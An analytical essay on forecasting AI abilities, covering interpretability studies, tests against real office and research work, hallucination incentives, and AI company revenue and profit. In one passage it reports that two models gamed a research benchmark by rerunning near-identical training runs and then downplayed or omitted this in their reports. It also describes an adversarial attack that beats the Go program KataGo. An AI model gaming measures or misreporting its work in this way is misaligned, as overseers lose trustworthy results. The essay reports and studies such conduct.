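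Someone who measured the rotation machinery could have forecast the jump, while someone who had only the scores on new sums, which had been flat until then, would have forecast no change. This is one of the clearest cases in which internal evidence predicts something that past scores don't. But Nanda and colleagues knew what to measure because they had already analyzed a network that had made the jump. Nobody knows what the machinery would look like for an ability that no network has yet acquired.

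It is also uncertain how often this delay occurs outside small exercises. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) produced it with images, language and molecules, and removed it from arithmetic. They attribute it to a mismatch between how training and test errors depend on the magnitude of a network's parameters. So not every system goes through the delay, and a forecaster can't assume that a model with flat test scores is about to improve.

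### Probable answers and correct definitions

*Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy and colleagues, 2023) predicted which errors language models would make from how they are built and what they are trained on, whereas most sceptics explained failures after seeing them. The paper reasoned that a model trained to predict text should do better when the right answer is a probable piece of text, even in tasks where probability ought to be irrelevant.

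A simple cipher is a good test. The code known as rot-13 moves every letter 13 places along the alphabet, so that "cat" becomes "png". The rule is equally easy whether the hidden message is ordinary or bizarre. Yet GPT-4 decoded a simple cipher correctly 51 per cent of the time when the message was a probable sentence and 13 per cent when it was an improbable one. A system that only followed the rule, letter by letter, would have had no reason to show this gap. (McCoy and colleagues also think it remarkable that a next-word predictor can decode rot-13 at all.)

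People reading bad handwriting also guess from context. Anyone who sees "she was tired and went to b_d" will fill in the missing letter, and such guesses are sometimes wrong. The result could therefore come from a model that knows the rule but applies it unreliably and guesses the rest. For forecasting, the size of the gap and how long it lasts matter more than what we call it. When the researchers later tested OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model, it did much better than its predecessors but was still more accurate when the answer was probable. The sceptical prediction about the kind of error was right, but 13 per cent was not a limit. As with the Tower of Hanoi, a model that can run a short program avoids the problem altogether.

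*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) argues that a language model can correctly answer the "keystone" questions used to test people's understanding of a concept without having grasped the concept. A few well-chosen questions are enough to test people because people misunderstand things in a limited number of ways. For example, a student who correctly explains the ABAB rhyme scheme, in which the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth, can nearly always recognise an example. A model might explain the scheme perfectly and then write a verse that doesn't rhyme. If models fail in this way, tests designed for people will overestimate what they can do.

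A forecaster who wants to know whether a model can use a concept should test its use and give less weight to the model's definition of it. This advice holds despite two fair objections to the argument. First, explaining and doing are different skills in people too, and many people who could define a sonnet would struggle to write one, so the comparison needs people to attempt the same follow-up tasks. Second, a failed follow-up, like the cipher result, is evidence about one model at one date.

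### Beating champions and losing to a trick

Go programs have been stronger than the best people for years. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), researchers looked for weaknesses in KataGo, one of the strongest, by training a second program to beat it. The second program learned to let KataGo build a chain of stones that closes into a ring, then surround the ring and capture it. One of the researchers, a good Go player, learned this strategy and beat several superhuman programs without a computer's help. The strategy still worked when KataGo examined up to ten million positions per move.

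KataGo's developers added games of this kind to its training, but *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports that a new version of the attack won 65 per cent of its games against the December 2023 version of KataGo. The developers trained on that attack too, but a further version won 56 per cent of its games against the May 2024 program, even when KataGo examined 65,536 positions per move. The added training made the attack harder but didn't remove the weakness.

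These results are the best support for the claim that some errors persist, because developers knew about the weakness, had plenty of computing power and tried to fix it. They also show why forecasters have to specify who chooses the problems. Suppose the dangerous ring arises in one ordinary game in 10,000. Fixing the weakness would improve KataGo's win rate in ordinary games by at most 0.01 percentage points, which nobody would notice. But an opponent who aims for the ring every time can win more than half the games. Nora could be right to forecast that the program will beat any champion who plays normally, and Tom could also be right to forecast that it will lose to a much weaker player who has read the paper.

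The difference between good test scores and an accurate internal model matters wherever someone benefits from a system's mistakes. A program that checks invoices may be nearly perfect on honest ones and still be easy for a patient fraudster to fool. Few people would gain from fooling a program that translates menus, so its average accuracy is a much better guide to how well it will work in use.

### Looking inside or testing more widely

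Evidence about a system's internal model may predict its failures better than its scores on varied tests do. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), a survey of research into how networks compute their answers, calls predicting behaviour in new situations "arguably impossible" without such evidence.

The taxi experiment doesn't fit that claim well. The probe was the only test that looked inside the networks, and its results were reassuring. The tests that exposed the faulty maps used only the networks' predictions about routes. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) also warns that probes can wrongly suggest a sound internal model, because a network can contain information it doesn't use. The paper mentions that other researchers did find internal models consistent with the real game in chess-playing language models. Networks can clearly form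 accurate internal models, but a single probe isn't enough to establish that a network has one.

In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) set up the comparison more carefully. They trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of brackets as acceptable or unacceptable. The counting rule accepts a string if it has as many opening as closing brackets. The nesting rule also requires every bracket to open before it closes. Both rules accept "(())" and reject "(()", but only the counting rule accepts ")(". The training data left out strings like ")(", so both rules fitted it equally well.

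All 270 networks scored at least 99 per cent on strings of the familiar kind. On the new strings, some followed the nesting rule, others followed the counting rule, and a few used a cruder rule based only on the first bracket. A network's score on familiar strings gave hardly any clue to which rule it would follow, but its internal activity on those strings was informative. Networks with components that tracked where the nesting broke down were much more likely to follow the nesting rule on the new strings.

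These components didn't always cause the behaviour they predicted. When Li and colleagues disabled one type, the networks became worse at following the nesting rule, as expected, but disabling another type made them better at it. A forecaster can still use such components as evidence, just as a falling barometer predicts rain without causing it. But Li and colleagues had hundreds of networks to compare and knew which two rules to look for. Anyone who thought to test a network on ")(" could have identified its rule from the answer, without looking inside.

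In *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers*, Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues (2026) studied 20 image classifiers that people use, each published in two versions, with the second scoring higher on the standard ImageNet test. They forecast which version would adapt better to nine other sets of pictures, including flowers, cars and food.

Such a network represents each picture as a point in a space with many dimensions, and the pictures of cows form a cloud of points. If the cloud spreads across only a few dimensions, the network may be relying on a few convenient features, such as the grass that cows usually stand on. Chou and colleagues predicted that the version whose clouds spread across more dimensions would adapt better. They were right in 92 of the 126 comparisons (73 per cent) in which their measure differed clearly between the two versions. In the same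 comparisons, the version with the higher ImageNet score adapted better only about a third of the time, which is worse than chance.

The measure was right about only one of the nine sets for the largest vision transformer tested. It also failed on pictures of the same objects with noise or altered brightness, where ordinary test accuracy was the best predictor. Internal evidence was most useful when the task changed substantially, which is also when forecasters most need help.

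Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, tested the small version of Llama 3. One task was to determine whether an item's price fell between two limits. They first located the internal activity that represented the comparison by copying activity from one question into another and checking that the answer changed as it should. They then altered the questions in ways that shouldn't matter, such as replacing the dollar sign with a lira sign, and used that activity to predict which answers would be wrong. They mainly compared this method with predictions based on the model's confidence, the probability it gave to its answer.

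The table shows the chance that each method ranks a correct answer above a wrong one, for four of the ten alterations. Guessing would give 0.5.

| Change to the questions | Model's accuracy before and after | Best confidence score | Internal evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different currency sign | 96% → 91% | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| People's names in a sentence-completion task come from another language | 98% → 83% | 0.77 | 0.997 |
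| Distracting text in multiple-choice exams | 65% → 55% | 0.77 | 0.81 |
| Longer prompts in an instruction-following task | 97% → 96% | 0.93 | 0.86 |

Internal evidence did better in eight of the ten cases. Its advantage was large where the researchers knew the model's method, and small for exams that mix law with algebra, where no single method applies. On familiar exam questions, confidence did about as well. This approach can catch errors once a question has arrived, but it doesn't predict how a model will do on next year's work.

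Knowing a mechanism can also make a forecaster too pessimistic. Researchers had found a circuit, or working part, in GPT-2 that completes sentences such as "When Anna and Ben left, Ben gave a book to". The accepted description was that it finds the repeated name and picks the other one. *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues, 2024) tested sentences that broke its assumptions and concluded that such circuits may be more flexible than researchers had thought. A forecaster who trusted the simple description would have expected too many failures.

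Forecasts from scores alone have improved too. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) collected results for 84 models on 133 benchmarks, with more than three-quarters of the entries missing, and estimated the missing scores from the rest. Its estimates put pairs of models in the right order 92 per cent of the time, allowing a margin of five points. This works because models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. The method can't estimate scores on a benchmark that no model has taken, and ranking two models doesn't show whether either could handle an unexpected change to a task, such as a detour in navigation.

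None of these experiments tests whether a forecaster who sees a model's internals can predict its performance on an unfamiliar task better than one who sees a wide range of its test scores. Internal evidence has so far outperformed fairly weak alternatives, such as a single test score or a model's confidence. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) still describes detecting failures on new kinds of input as a significant challenge for methods that examine internals. When testers can guess which change will cause trouble, trying it is simpler and more reliable than using these methods. But internal evidence may be the only warning available if testers can't guess the change or the task doesn't exist yet.

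The experiments support the part of the sceptics' case about functional understanding, and Tom is right to ask how a system got its score. But they don't support a general forecast that language models will fail, because most of the clear failures come from small networks trained on one narrow task, or from language models that newer ones have outperformed. GPT-6 Astra's compact rules for the ARC-AGI-3 games are evidence against that forecast.

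Outsiders can't run most of the internal tests on leading models because companies keep the parameters private. For this reason, Vafa and colleagues had to use ordinary prompts in 2025 to ask o3, Claude and Gemini their questions about gravity. The companies have both the parameters and the test scores, so before trying a new model on an unfamiliar task, they could make one forecast from internal tests and another from the scores, then publish both with the result.

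## Whether success on tests carries over to ordinary work

The move from tests to ordinary work is the largest change of task that most forecasters care about. Test questions are usually short and clearly stated, with answers that someone can mark. A job may take weeks, its instructions leave out a lot, and two managers may disagree about whether the result is good.

Marcus expects little of AI's success in mathematics to carry over to ordinary work. He compared the Riemann proof to the chess program Deep Blue's victory over Garry Kasparov in 1997, which amazed people but "didn't generalize to all that much else". He also says he predicted in 2024 that methods relying on verification would help mathematics more than other fields, and that he has been right so far. Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, instead compared the proof to a company announcing a million tons of uranium enriched to 15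 per cent. That is below weapons grade, but the same process may soon reach it.

Marcus and Yudkowsky could agree about every test score to date and still make very different forecasts about how well AI will do a job. How much their forecasts differ depends largely on how long the job is and who catches the mistakes.

### One mistake in a hundred

Suppose Tom thinks an AI bookkeeper will get 99 per cent of its entries right, and Nora thinks 99.9 per cent. On a test of 200 separate entries, Tom expects about two mistakes and Nora expects none or perhaps one, so they forecast nearly the same score. A month's accounts for a small company might take 100 entries, and one wrong entry makes the totals wrong. As with the 100-step task earlier, Tom's forecast gives about a 37 per cent chance of a correct set of accounts, and Nora's gives about 90 per cent.

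Both figures assume that mistakes are independent and that nobody fixes them. Both assumptions are often false in real work. If the bookkeeper checks its totals against the bank statement, and so finds and fixes nine out of ten of its mistakes, only one entry in 1,000 stays wrong. Tom should then forecast 90 per cent too, without changing his estimate of how often the system makes mistakes.

Mistakes can also cluster. A system that gets 1 per cent of entries wrong might make all its mistakes on the one client in ten whose type of business it can't handle. It would produce correct accounts for the other 90 per cent of clients, but trying again wouldn't fix the rest.

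Outside mathematics, most work has no checker as strict as Lean. Suppose a model solves a hard problem in one attempt out of 1,000, and the person checking its answers accepts one wrong answer in 100. Out of 100,000 attempts, 100 are right and 99,900 are wrong. The checker accepts the 100 right answers and 999 of the wrong ones, so only about one accepted answer in eleven is right. If the model were right in one attempt out of ten, about 92 per cent of the answers the same checker accepted would be right.

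An imperfect check is therefore good enough for work that a system usually gets right, but it is a poor way to pick out a rare success from many attempts. This gives Marcus a reason for his forecast that doesn't depend on what the system understands.

### Marking a model like an employee

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tests models on work its own staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. The models have to gather background and use tools as an employee would, and Epoch marks the results by the standards it applies to employees (Hong, Burnham and Bye 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). A score of 100 per cent would mean that Epoch could hand the task over to the model. In October 2026 the best two of six models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65 per cent.

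GPT-6 Astra had almost perfect scores on tests that look much harder. It scored 98 per cent on the most difficult tier of FrontierMath, according to OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*. Hong and colleagues warn that meeting 65 per cent of the requirements doesn't mean the models are two-thirds of the way to automation, because they may have met the easier ones. Epoch would have rejected or returned every one of these pieces of work if an employee had submitted it.

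One of Astra's errors is the kind a sceptic about functional understanding would predict. Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their token limit too low, so 22 per cent of the runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. Someone who grasped how the limit worked would have suspected the limit first, though people make such mistakes too.

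Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reported another round of tests in November. Again, none of the six models met the employee standard on any task, although two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. Fable 5.2 averaged 82 per cent and GPT-6.2 Astra 65, even though the two are roughly level on Epoch's index of benchmark scores. The index had matched performance on the tasks more closely in October. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, reported index scores of 166 for GPT-6 Astra and 164 for Fable 5.1, and the two did equally well on Epoch's tasks.

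Hong also found that the models preferred their own output to better work by people. This matters for the bookkeeping arithmetic because a system that can't tell when its own work is worse is unlikely to repair it.

No model met the standard on any task, partly because Epoch had already removed a basic chart-making task from the set. Fable 5.1 produced an acceptable chart on the first try most of the time, and Epoch now partly automates that step. If Epoch keeps removing the tasks that models can do, it will keep reporting that models fail at the rest. A forecaster would learn more from the number of tasks removed each year.

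The ranking of models also changes with the choice of work. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks from eleven fields, including finance, law and chip design, though they rated it poorly at software engineering. They chose fields where they expect the strongest models to matter most and left out others, such as government and real estate. Neither their set of tasks nor Epoch's, which comes from a single research group, is a sample of what most people do at work.

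### What researchers hand over

OpenAI can draw on a larger record, the tasks its own researchers give to coding agents, models that use tools to carry out long tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) estimates how often these agents finish without human help. The following figures come from EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

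| Time the task would take a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

If agents made fatal mistakes at a constant rate, doubling the length of a task would square the chance of success. A success rate of 46 per cent on shorter tasks would then imply about 21 per cent (0.46²) on longer ones, and March's 23 per cent would imply about 5 per cent. The estimates for longer tasks are well above both figures. Agents may be repairing some of their mistakes, or the mistakes may cluster in certain tasks. Researchers may also be more careful about which long tasks they give agents. OpenAI warned that researchers may have changed what they assign since March, so the rise could come partly from better delegation.

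Success also depended on the kind of work. Between August and mid-October, OpenAI put the success rate at 79 per cent for watching training runs for problems, but only 25 per cent for writing the code that runs models and serves them to users. Programmers can test such code for speed and correct output, so it ought to be fairly easy to check. The low rate suggests that success depends on more than how easily work can be checked, though the coding tasks may simply have been longer.

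These tasks also come already specified by a researcher. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) announced in September that the company had reached its goal of an automated "research intern". OpenAI defined this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People at OpenAI still set the priorities and judge which ideas to pursue. The company hopes to have an automated AI researcher, still under human supervision, by March 2028.

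### Research without instructions

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tests the part that OpenAI leaves to people. The researchers got the central questions of two unpublished papers from the papers' authors. They gave each question to an agent based on Claude Opus 4.8, with six days, $3,000 for using the model and further credits for experiments. The agents could search the web, but the answers weren't online. The original authors then reviewed the agents' papers as they would conference submissions.

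Kirgis and colleagues chose these reviewers because ordinary peer review is unreliable. NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, twice had two committees judge the same papers. The committees disagreed on roughly a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the conference had repeated the process.

The agents did all the engineering without help, but their papers scored 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. They proposed hypotheses close to the original authors', but tested them on small or artificial datasets and presented weak negative results as substantial findings. They abandoned their most ambitious aims within ten hours. Both agents finished with more than half of the model budget unspent, so a lack of money doesn't explain the results.

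A lack of criticism doesn't explain these failures either. The agents sent drafts to AI reviewers, which never recommended acceptance in dozens of rounds and raised many of the objections that the human reviewers later made. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats. An AI bookkeeper that behaved this way would notice wrong totals and attach a note instead of correcting them. The agents also exceeded a strict length limit, which any word processor can check.

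Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. The team also included Kapoor and Narayanan, who had already forecast slow progress. However, another run on one of the questions with GPT-5.6 Sol reproduced nearly every failure, and the team published most of the material so that others could judge it.

Agents may do badly at such research even when they have a score to improve. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol to invent a training method that would beat a strong existing one on set measures. Each model had 3,000 hours of processor time and no internet access. Owen and Bye compared the results with a recently published method that neither model had seen, in which an AI learns from its own earlier mistakes. After adjusting for slower training, they found that Sol achieved 15 per cent of that method's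 gain, seemingly by copying older techniques. Fable 5 achieved no real improvement.

Two newer models had probably seen the published method in their training data and still failed to match it, so their difficulty was partly in carrying out an idea, not only in having one. Owen and Bye also note that progress has been exceptionally fast and that these models score far better than models from a year earlier would have. Their test is evidence against the claim that AI already does well wherever people can measure the result, but it is much weaker evidence about how AI will perform in 2028.

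The measure could be gamed. Both models repeated almost identical training runs so that a useless method would look better by chance. If luck typically moves a run's score by one point (one standard deviation), the best of ten runs will be about 1.5 points too high on average. Lean, by contrast, rejects a false proof however many times it is submitted.

### False statements

Both models wrote misleading reports on this work. Fable 5 mentioned the repeated runs only in passing, and Sol left them out. The reports also described the methods as more original than they were. Sceptics have long forecast that AI systems would keep making things up, because they think nothing inside a language model tracks what is true. Marcus still held in November 2026 that AI wasn't trustworthy enough for many uses.

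*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Adam Kalai and colleagues, 2025) attributes models' false statements to the way developers train and score them. Some facts, such as a little-known person's birthday, follow no pattern, so a model can only guess them if they rarely appear in its training data. Most tests reward guessing. If a right answer earns one point, and a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn nothing, a model that is 20 per cent sure of an answer gains 0.2 points on average by guessing. If a wrong answer instead lost one point, the same guess would lose 0.6 points on average (0.2 − 0.8), and the model would score better by answering "I don't know".

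These explanations lead to different forecasts. If Kalai and colleagues are right, developers can make false statements much rarer by changing the scoring, even if the model learns nothing new about the world. If the main cause is a missing world model, changing the scoring should help much less, because the model will often be confident when it is wrong. Anyone testing these forecasts has to report how many questions the model answers as well as how many it gets wrong, since a model that always says "I don't know" makes no false statements.

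The misleading reports in Owen and Bye's test fit the incentive explanation better. The models noted in their reasoning that repeating the runs would falsely raise their scores, and Fable 5 described its purpose as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the trained model). It apparently had the relevant fact and left it out of the report. Owen and Bye are unsure how far this was deliberate cheating, confusion or incoherent behaviour. They also point out that the reports weren't directly untrue, so counting false statements would have missed the problem.

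The sceptics have so far been right that false and misleading statements would persist, at least where nothing checks them. Aaronson's observation that only AI results without Lean certificates have needed retraction supports this. But the forecast is weak, because any error rate above zero would fulfil it. A useful forecast would give the error rate for a particular kind of document. If one statement in 100 is false, a report with 300 statements has only a 5 per cent chance of containing no false ones, so a person has to check them all. If one in 10,000 is false, the chance is 97 per cent, and many employers would stop checking.

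### Four explanations of the gap

If a model solves research-level mathematics but fails at a research group's office work, a sceptic can say that it lacks functional understanding of the office work, as Astra's mistake about the token limit suggests. There are at least three other possible explanations, and they lead to different forecasts.

One explanation is that models don't learn on the job. Patel, a podcaster, says in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026) that GPT-6 "can solve Millennium Prize problems, but it can't be my video editor". He has argued for a year and a half that models lack basic learning abilities and that this makes them less productive. A human editor learns over several months which cuts an employer dislikes, while a model whose parameters stay fixed has to rely on the notes it keeps. This explanation fits the agents that received dozens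 of reviews and hardly changed course. It doesn't explain as well why they broke the page limit, which they were given at the start.

Models may also lack context, the background knowledge that colleagues share and seldom write down. More context would help in many jobs, but it wasn't enough in one of Epoch's design tasks, where Fable 5.1 received many examples of the group's style and still produced a chart with too much information.

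Finally, companies may have trained models mostly on tasks that a program can score. Hong and colleagues found that models did better at coding and data analysis than at tasks involving judgement, which fits this explanation. OpenAI's 25 per cent for code that serves models is harder to explain this way.

All four could be partly true. An experiment could separate them by having a model keep a small company's accounts for a year alongside a new human employee and changing one condition at a time.

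| Explanation | Forecast for the next few years | Result that would favour it |
|---|---|---|
| Missing context | Models improve at work as firms connect them to their files and messages, even without further training | A complete file on the company closes most of the gap in the first month |
| No learning on the job | Models do well on short assignments and fall behind in long ones until researchers find a way for them to learn in use | With the complete file, the model matches the employee in January but is far behind by June |
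| Training concentrated on checkable tasks | Models improve at one kind of work after another, as companies build practice tasks for each | Practice on other companies' accounts closes the gap, but work without practice, such as payroll, doesn't improve |
| Missing functional understanding | Models handle routine cases well and fail when circumstances change | The model keeps up until a tax rule changes, then misapplies the new rule even though it has the text |

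If the main problem is that models lack context, Nora can reasonably forecast a competent AI bookkeeper soon, because connecting a model to a company's files needs no scientific advance. If models have to learn on the job, her forecast depends on an invention, and nobody can predict when it will arrive. Even if Tom is right that models lack functional understanding of bookkeeping, he could be wrong to forecast that they will fail at a company whose circumstances rarely change.

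### Patel's change of forecast

Patel has doubted for some time that current models can do most jobs, but in November 2026 he sharply shortened his forecast. Earlier that year, he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026), he expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and the best experts in every field by 2030.

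He gave progress in mathematics as a major reason. In 2023 models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers, and in 2026 one solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. The philosopher Toby Ord had written that there was very little evidence that AI could ask powerful questions or find profound new fields of mathematics. Patel replied that AI had solved the problem without that ability. This is close to Litt's point about substitution. Patel thinks the missing ability matters even less in AI research, because companies want methods that work and have made most of their progress without much new theory.

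Patel's forecast doesn't require today's skills to transfer to ordinary work. He accepts that models are still worse than people at almost everything, but he expects them to become very good at AI research, which he thinks has plenty of measurable goals, and then to produce more generally capable successors. In his view, a single year of this could bring as much progress as the step from GPT-3 to GPT-6. So his forecast could come true even if Marcus is right that success in mathematics doesn't carry over to contracts and tax returns.

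There is some evidence for the first step. Patel reports that METR's staff spent three months inside Anthropic and concluded that the company's progress on well-scoped tasks was twice as fast as a year earlier, and that AI was probably responsible for most of the increase. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) assessed public models separately in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* and report that these abilities are also getting harder to measure.

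Patel's argument is most vulnerable on measurement. A reader, Cindy Wu, objected that much of the work of building general AI is turning vague goals into measures that a system can't game. Patel answered that good measures already exist, such as the loss on unseen text, how fast a system masters a new video game, and whether one trained only on text from before 1700 could work out general relativity. Yet GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9 per cent on ARC-AGI-3's unfamiliar games, with extra memory, but 65 per cent on Epoch's office tasks. Those games are small and turn-based, so Patel could fairly ask for a harder version of the test.

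A harder version of this test may arrive soon. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) records the forecasts of Ege Erdil, another of the researchers who corrected the Chinchilla formula. Erdil expects that during 2027 AI will be able to beat any video game on Steam, the largest online shop for computer games, and to control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed. But his median date for the automation of all work is 2040. If Patel's measure is a good one, a system that can master any game on Steam should also come much closer to doing Epoch's work unaided. If it still needs an employee to correct its charts, the 13-year gap between Erdil's two dates will look more reasonable.

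## Whether economic outcomes can test claims about understanding

Sceptics say AI companies lose money because their products are unreliable, while scaling proponents cite soaring revenue as evidence that the products work, since customers wouldn't otherwise keep paying for them. Marcus argues that AI systems can't be reliable without world models, and that "without reliability, profits are limited". If he is right, a company's profits are evidence about whether its systems have world models.

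### From an internal model to a profit

Several steps connect functional understanding to economic outcomes. Functional understanding should make a system more reliable, which makes it more useful. People adopt useful products, their payments give the developer revenue, and whatever is left after costs is profit. Adoption can also raise productivity, the amount people produce per hour of work, whether or not the developer makes any money.

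Other things affect the outcome at every step. Suppose a system with functional understanding has a 90 per cent chance of being reliable, and a system without it has a 30 per cent chance. Suppose also that the chance of a good result at each later step is 75 per cent after a good result and 25 per cent after a bad one. These figures are invented, but they illustrate how the likelihood ratio falls with each further step.

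| Good result | What else affects it | Chance with understanding | Chance without | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable system | Tools, automatic checks, practice on similar cases | 90% | 30% | 3.0 |
| Useful product | Cost of a mistake, ease of checking | 70% | 40% | 1.75 |
| Wide adoption | Regulation, legal liability, habits of work | 60% | 45% | 1.33 |
| High revenue | Prices, free rivals, advertising | 55% | 47.5% | 1.16 |
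| Profit | Competition, cost of computing, accounting rules | 52.5% | 48.75% | 1.08 |
| Higher productivity (following from adoption) | Reorganisation of work, the business cycle | 55% | 47.5% | 1.16 |

If Tom is 10 per cent confident that a system understands its subject, learning that it is reliable should raise his confidence to 25 per cent, a likelihood ratio of 3. Learning only that its developer makes a profit should raise it to just under 11 per cent. A loss is similarly uninformative, with a ratio of about 0.93. Profit would have the same ratio as reliability only if nobody ever made money from an unreliable product.

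### The dud forecast

In August 2023, Marcus published *What if Generative AI turned out to be a Dud?* The industry's revenue was then rumoured to be in the hundreds of millions of dollars, and he wrote that more "might never come". He called 1,000-fold growth possible but "mighty speculative", and thought OpenAI could struggle to justify its $29 billion valuation. His main reason was that models make things up, and he saw no sign of a solution. Eleven days later, his *The Rise and Fall of ChatGPT?* cited companies' trouble putting the technology to use and concluded that without deployment there would be no revenue.

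AI revenue has grown sharply since Marcus wrote. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that Anthropic took in $17 billion between July and September 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier. OpenAI's revenue for the same quarter rose by nearly half to $10 billion, according to The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*. At that rate, the two companies together take in $108 billion a year. If "hundreds of millions" meant $500 million, that is more than 200 times what the whole industry earned then.

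Most forecasters also underestimated revenue. Todd found that superforecasters had predicted the two companies would reach $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but that they passed $100 billion in July. Even *AI 2027* predicted that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, but Anthropic was earning about $65 billion a year that month. Todd's own forecast of $225 billion by the end of the year may turn out too high.

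Marcus was partly right about where the money would come from. He expected programmers to stay happy with AI assistants because they "have the training to detect and fix" the errors, and he expected lawyers and researchers to become discouraged. Coding tools did become Anthropic's great success with business customers. But he was wrong that coding and marketing copy could never support the valuations of 2023. He seems to have understood that customers will pay for unreliable output when they can check it, but to have underestimated how much work of that kind there was.

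Marcus also predicted that generative AI probably won't earn a trillion dollars a year if developers can't stop models from making things up. That forecast is still open. At the third quarter's growth rate, OpenAI and Anthropic together would pass a trillion dollars a year in about six quarters, though Anthropic's quarterly growth has already slowed from 144 per cent to 47 per cent. If they pass it while their models still invent facts, Marcus will have been wrong about how much reliability customers require, but he could still be right that the models lack something.

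### The same quarter, judged by profit

In *The great Generative AI unraveling*, published on 13 November 2026, Marcus reviewed his record and said little about revenue. He recalled warning in 2023 that companies using similar methods and data would have no lasting technical advantage, so they would fight price wars and struggle to make profits. Three years later, he wrote, prices have fallen, competition has increased "and profits remain elusive".

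OpenAI's results support him. Landymore (2026) reports in *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* that the company's operating loss grew to $10.9 billion in the same quarter that its revenue grew by half. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*, cites the *Wall Street Journal*'s judgement that OpenAI is still far from profitable.

Anthropic's results depend on which measure of profit one uses. All four figures below cover the same three months and come from Nolan's report or are calculated from it.

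| Measure | Result, July to September 2026 |
|---|---|
| Operating result | Loss of $0.6 billion |
| The same, without a $2 billion charge for matching employees' donations | Profit of about $1.4 billion |
| Adjusted result, which also leaves out pay in shares | Profit of about $2.6 billion |
| Net result | Loss of $23.3 billion |

The main causes of Anthropic's losses don't depend on what Claude understands. Most of the net loss is an accounting charge, made because the company's convertible notes, debts that can turn into shares, had become more valuable. Anthropic attributes the operating loss mainly to computing power bought at short notice, which costs much more than capacity under long contracts.

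Marcus's explanation of the missing profits doesn't depend on whether the models understand, either. If two companies sold systems that understood every subject perfectly, and customers could switch between them in an afternoon, competition would still push prices towards costs. Airlines fly people safely but often lose money because of this kind of competition. Anthropic says that price cuts and discounts took about $600 million off its revenue growth between the second and third quarters. Marcus can fairly claim to have predicted a price war, but the price war is poor evidence for his view that the models lack world models.

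### What share prices add

Marcus's forecasts have been least successful on valuations, as he admits. Mind Matters (2024) quotes his August 2024 post "Why the collapse of the Generative AI bubble may be imminent". In *25 AI Predictions for 2025* he said he had been "flat out wrong about investors", and in November 2026 he was surprised that high valuations had lasted so long. In his forecasts for 2026, he had called 2025 the year of the "peak bubble", but he added that valuations might rise before they fell, which makes the forecast hard to refute.

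On 16 November 2026, in *Game over, man?*, Marcus judged that the bubble had burst and that Anthropic would find it hard to sell shares that Thursday. Anthropic sold 980 million shares at $83 each, about $81 billion in all. ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026) reports that the shares closed 17 per cent higher, which valued the company at roughly $1.75 trillion. Marcus had estimated the previous week that Anthropic would be lucky to get $1.5 trillion, which was almost exactly its value at the $83 price.

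Investors had hoped for $2 trillion. *Anthropic Stock Sputters After Historic IPO* (Tangermann, 2026) links the gloomier mood to the resignation of Nvidia's chief executive over a scandal and to the election of lawmakers who oppose data centres. Marcus cites the same two events, neither of which changed any model's capabilities.

Investors can also lose money on a technology that works. Morningstar's *5 myths about AI’s economic impact, and what the data actually shows* cites nineteenth-century railways and the dot-com boom, which ruined many investors but raised productivity in the long run. Returns depend heavily on how much investors put in. According to Knowledge at Wharton's *Can AI Productivity Grow Fast Enough to Justify Big Tech’s Spending?* (2026), productivity may have to nearly triple for the largest technology companies' trillion-dollar investment to pay off. AI could transform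 many occupations without raising productivity that much.

### Hinton and the radiologists

Proponents have also misjudged the later steps. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists, the doctors who interpret medical scans, because it was obvious that neural networks would do better within five years, or perhaps ten. AI Forecast Ledger marks that forecast as missed, along with Sam Altman's forecast that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025.

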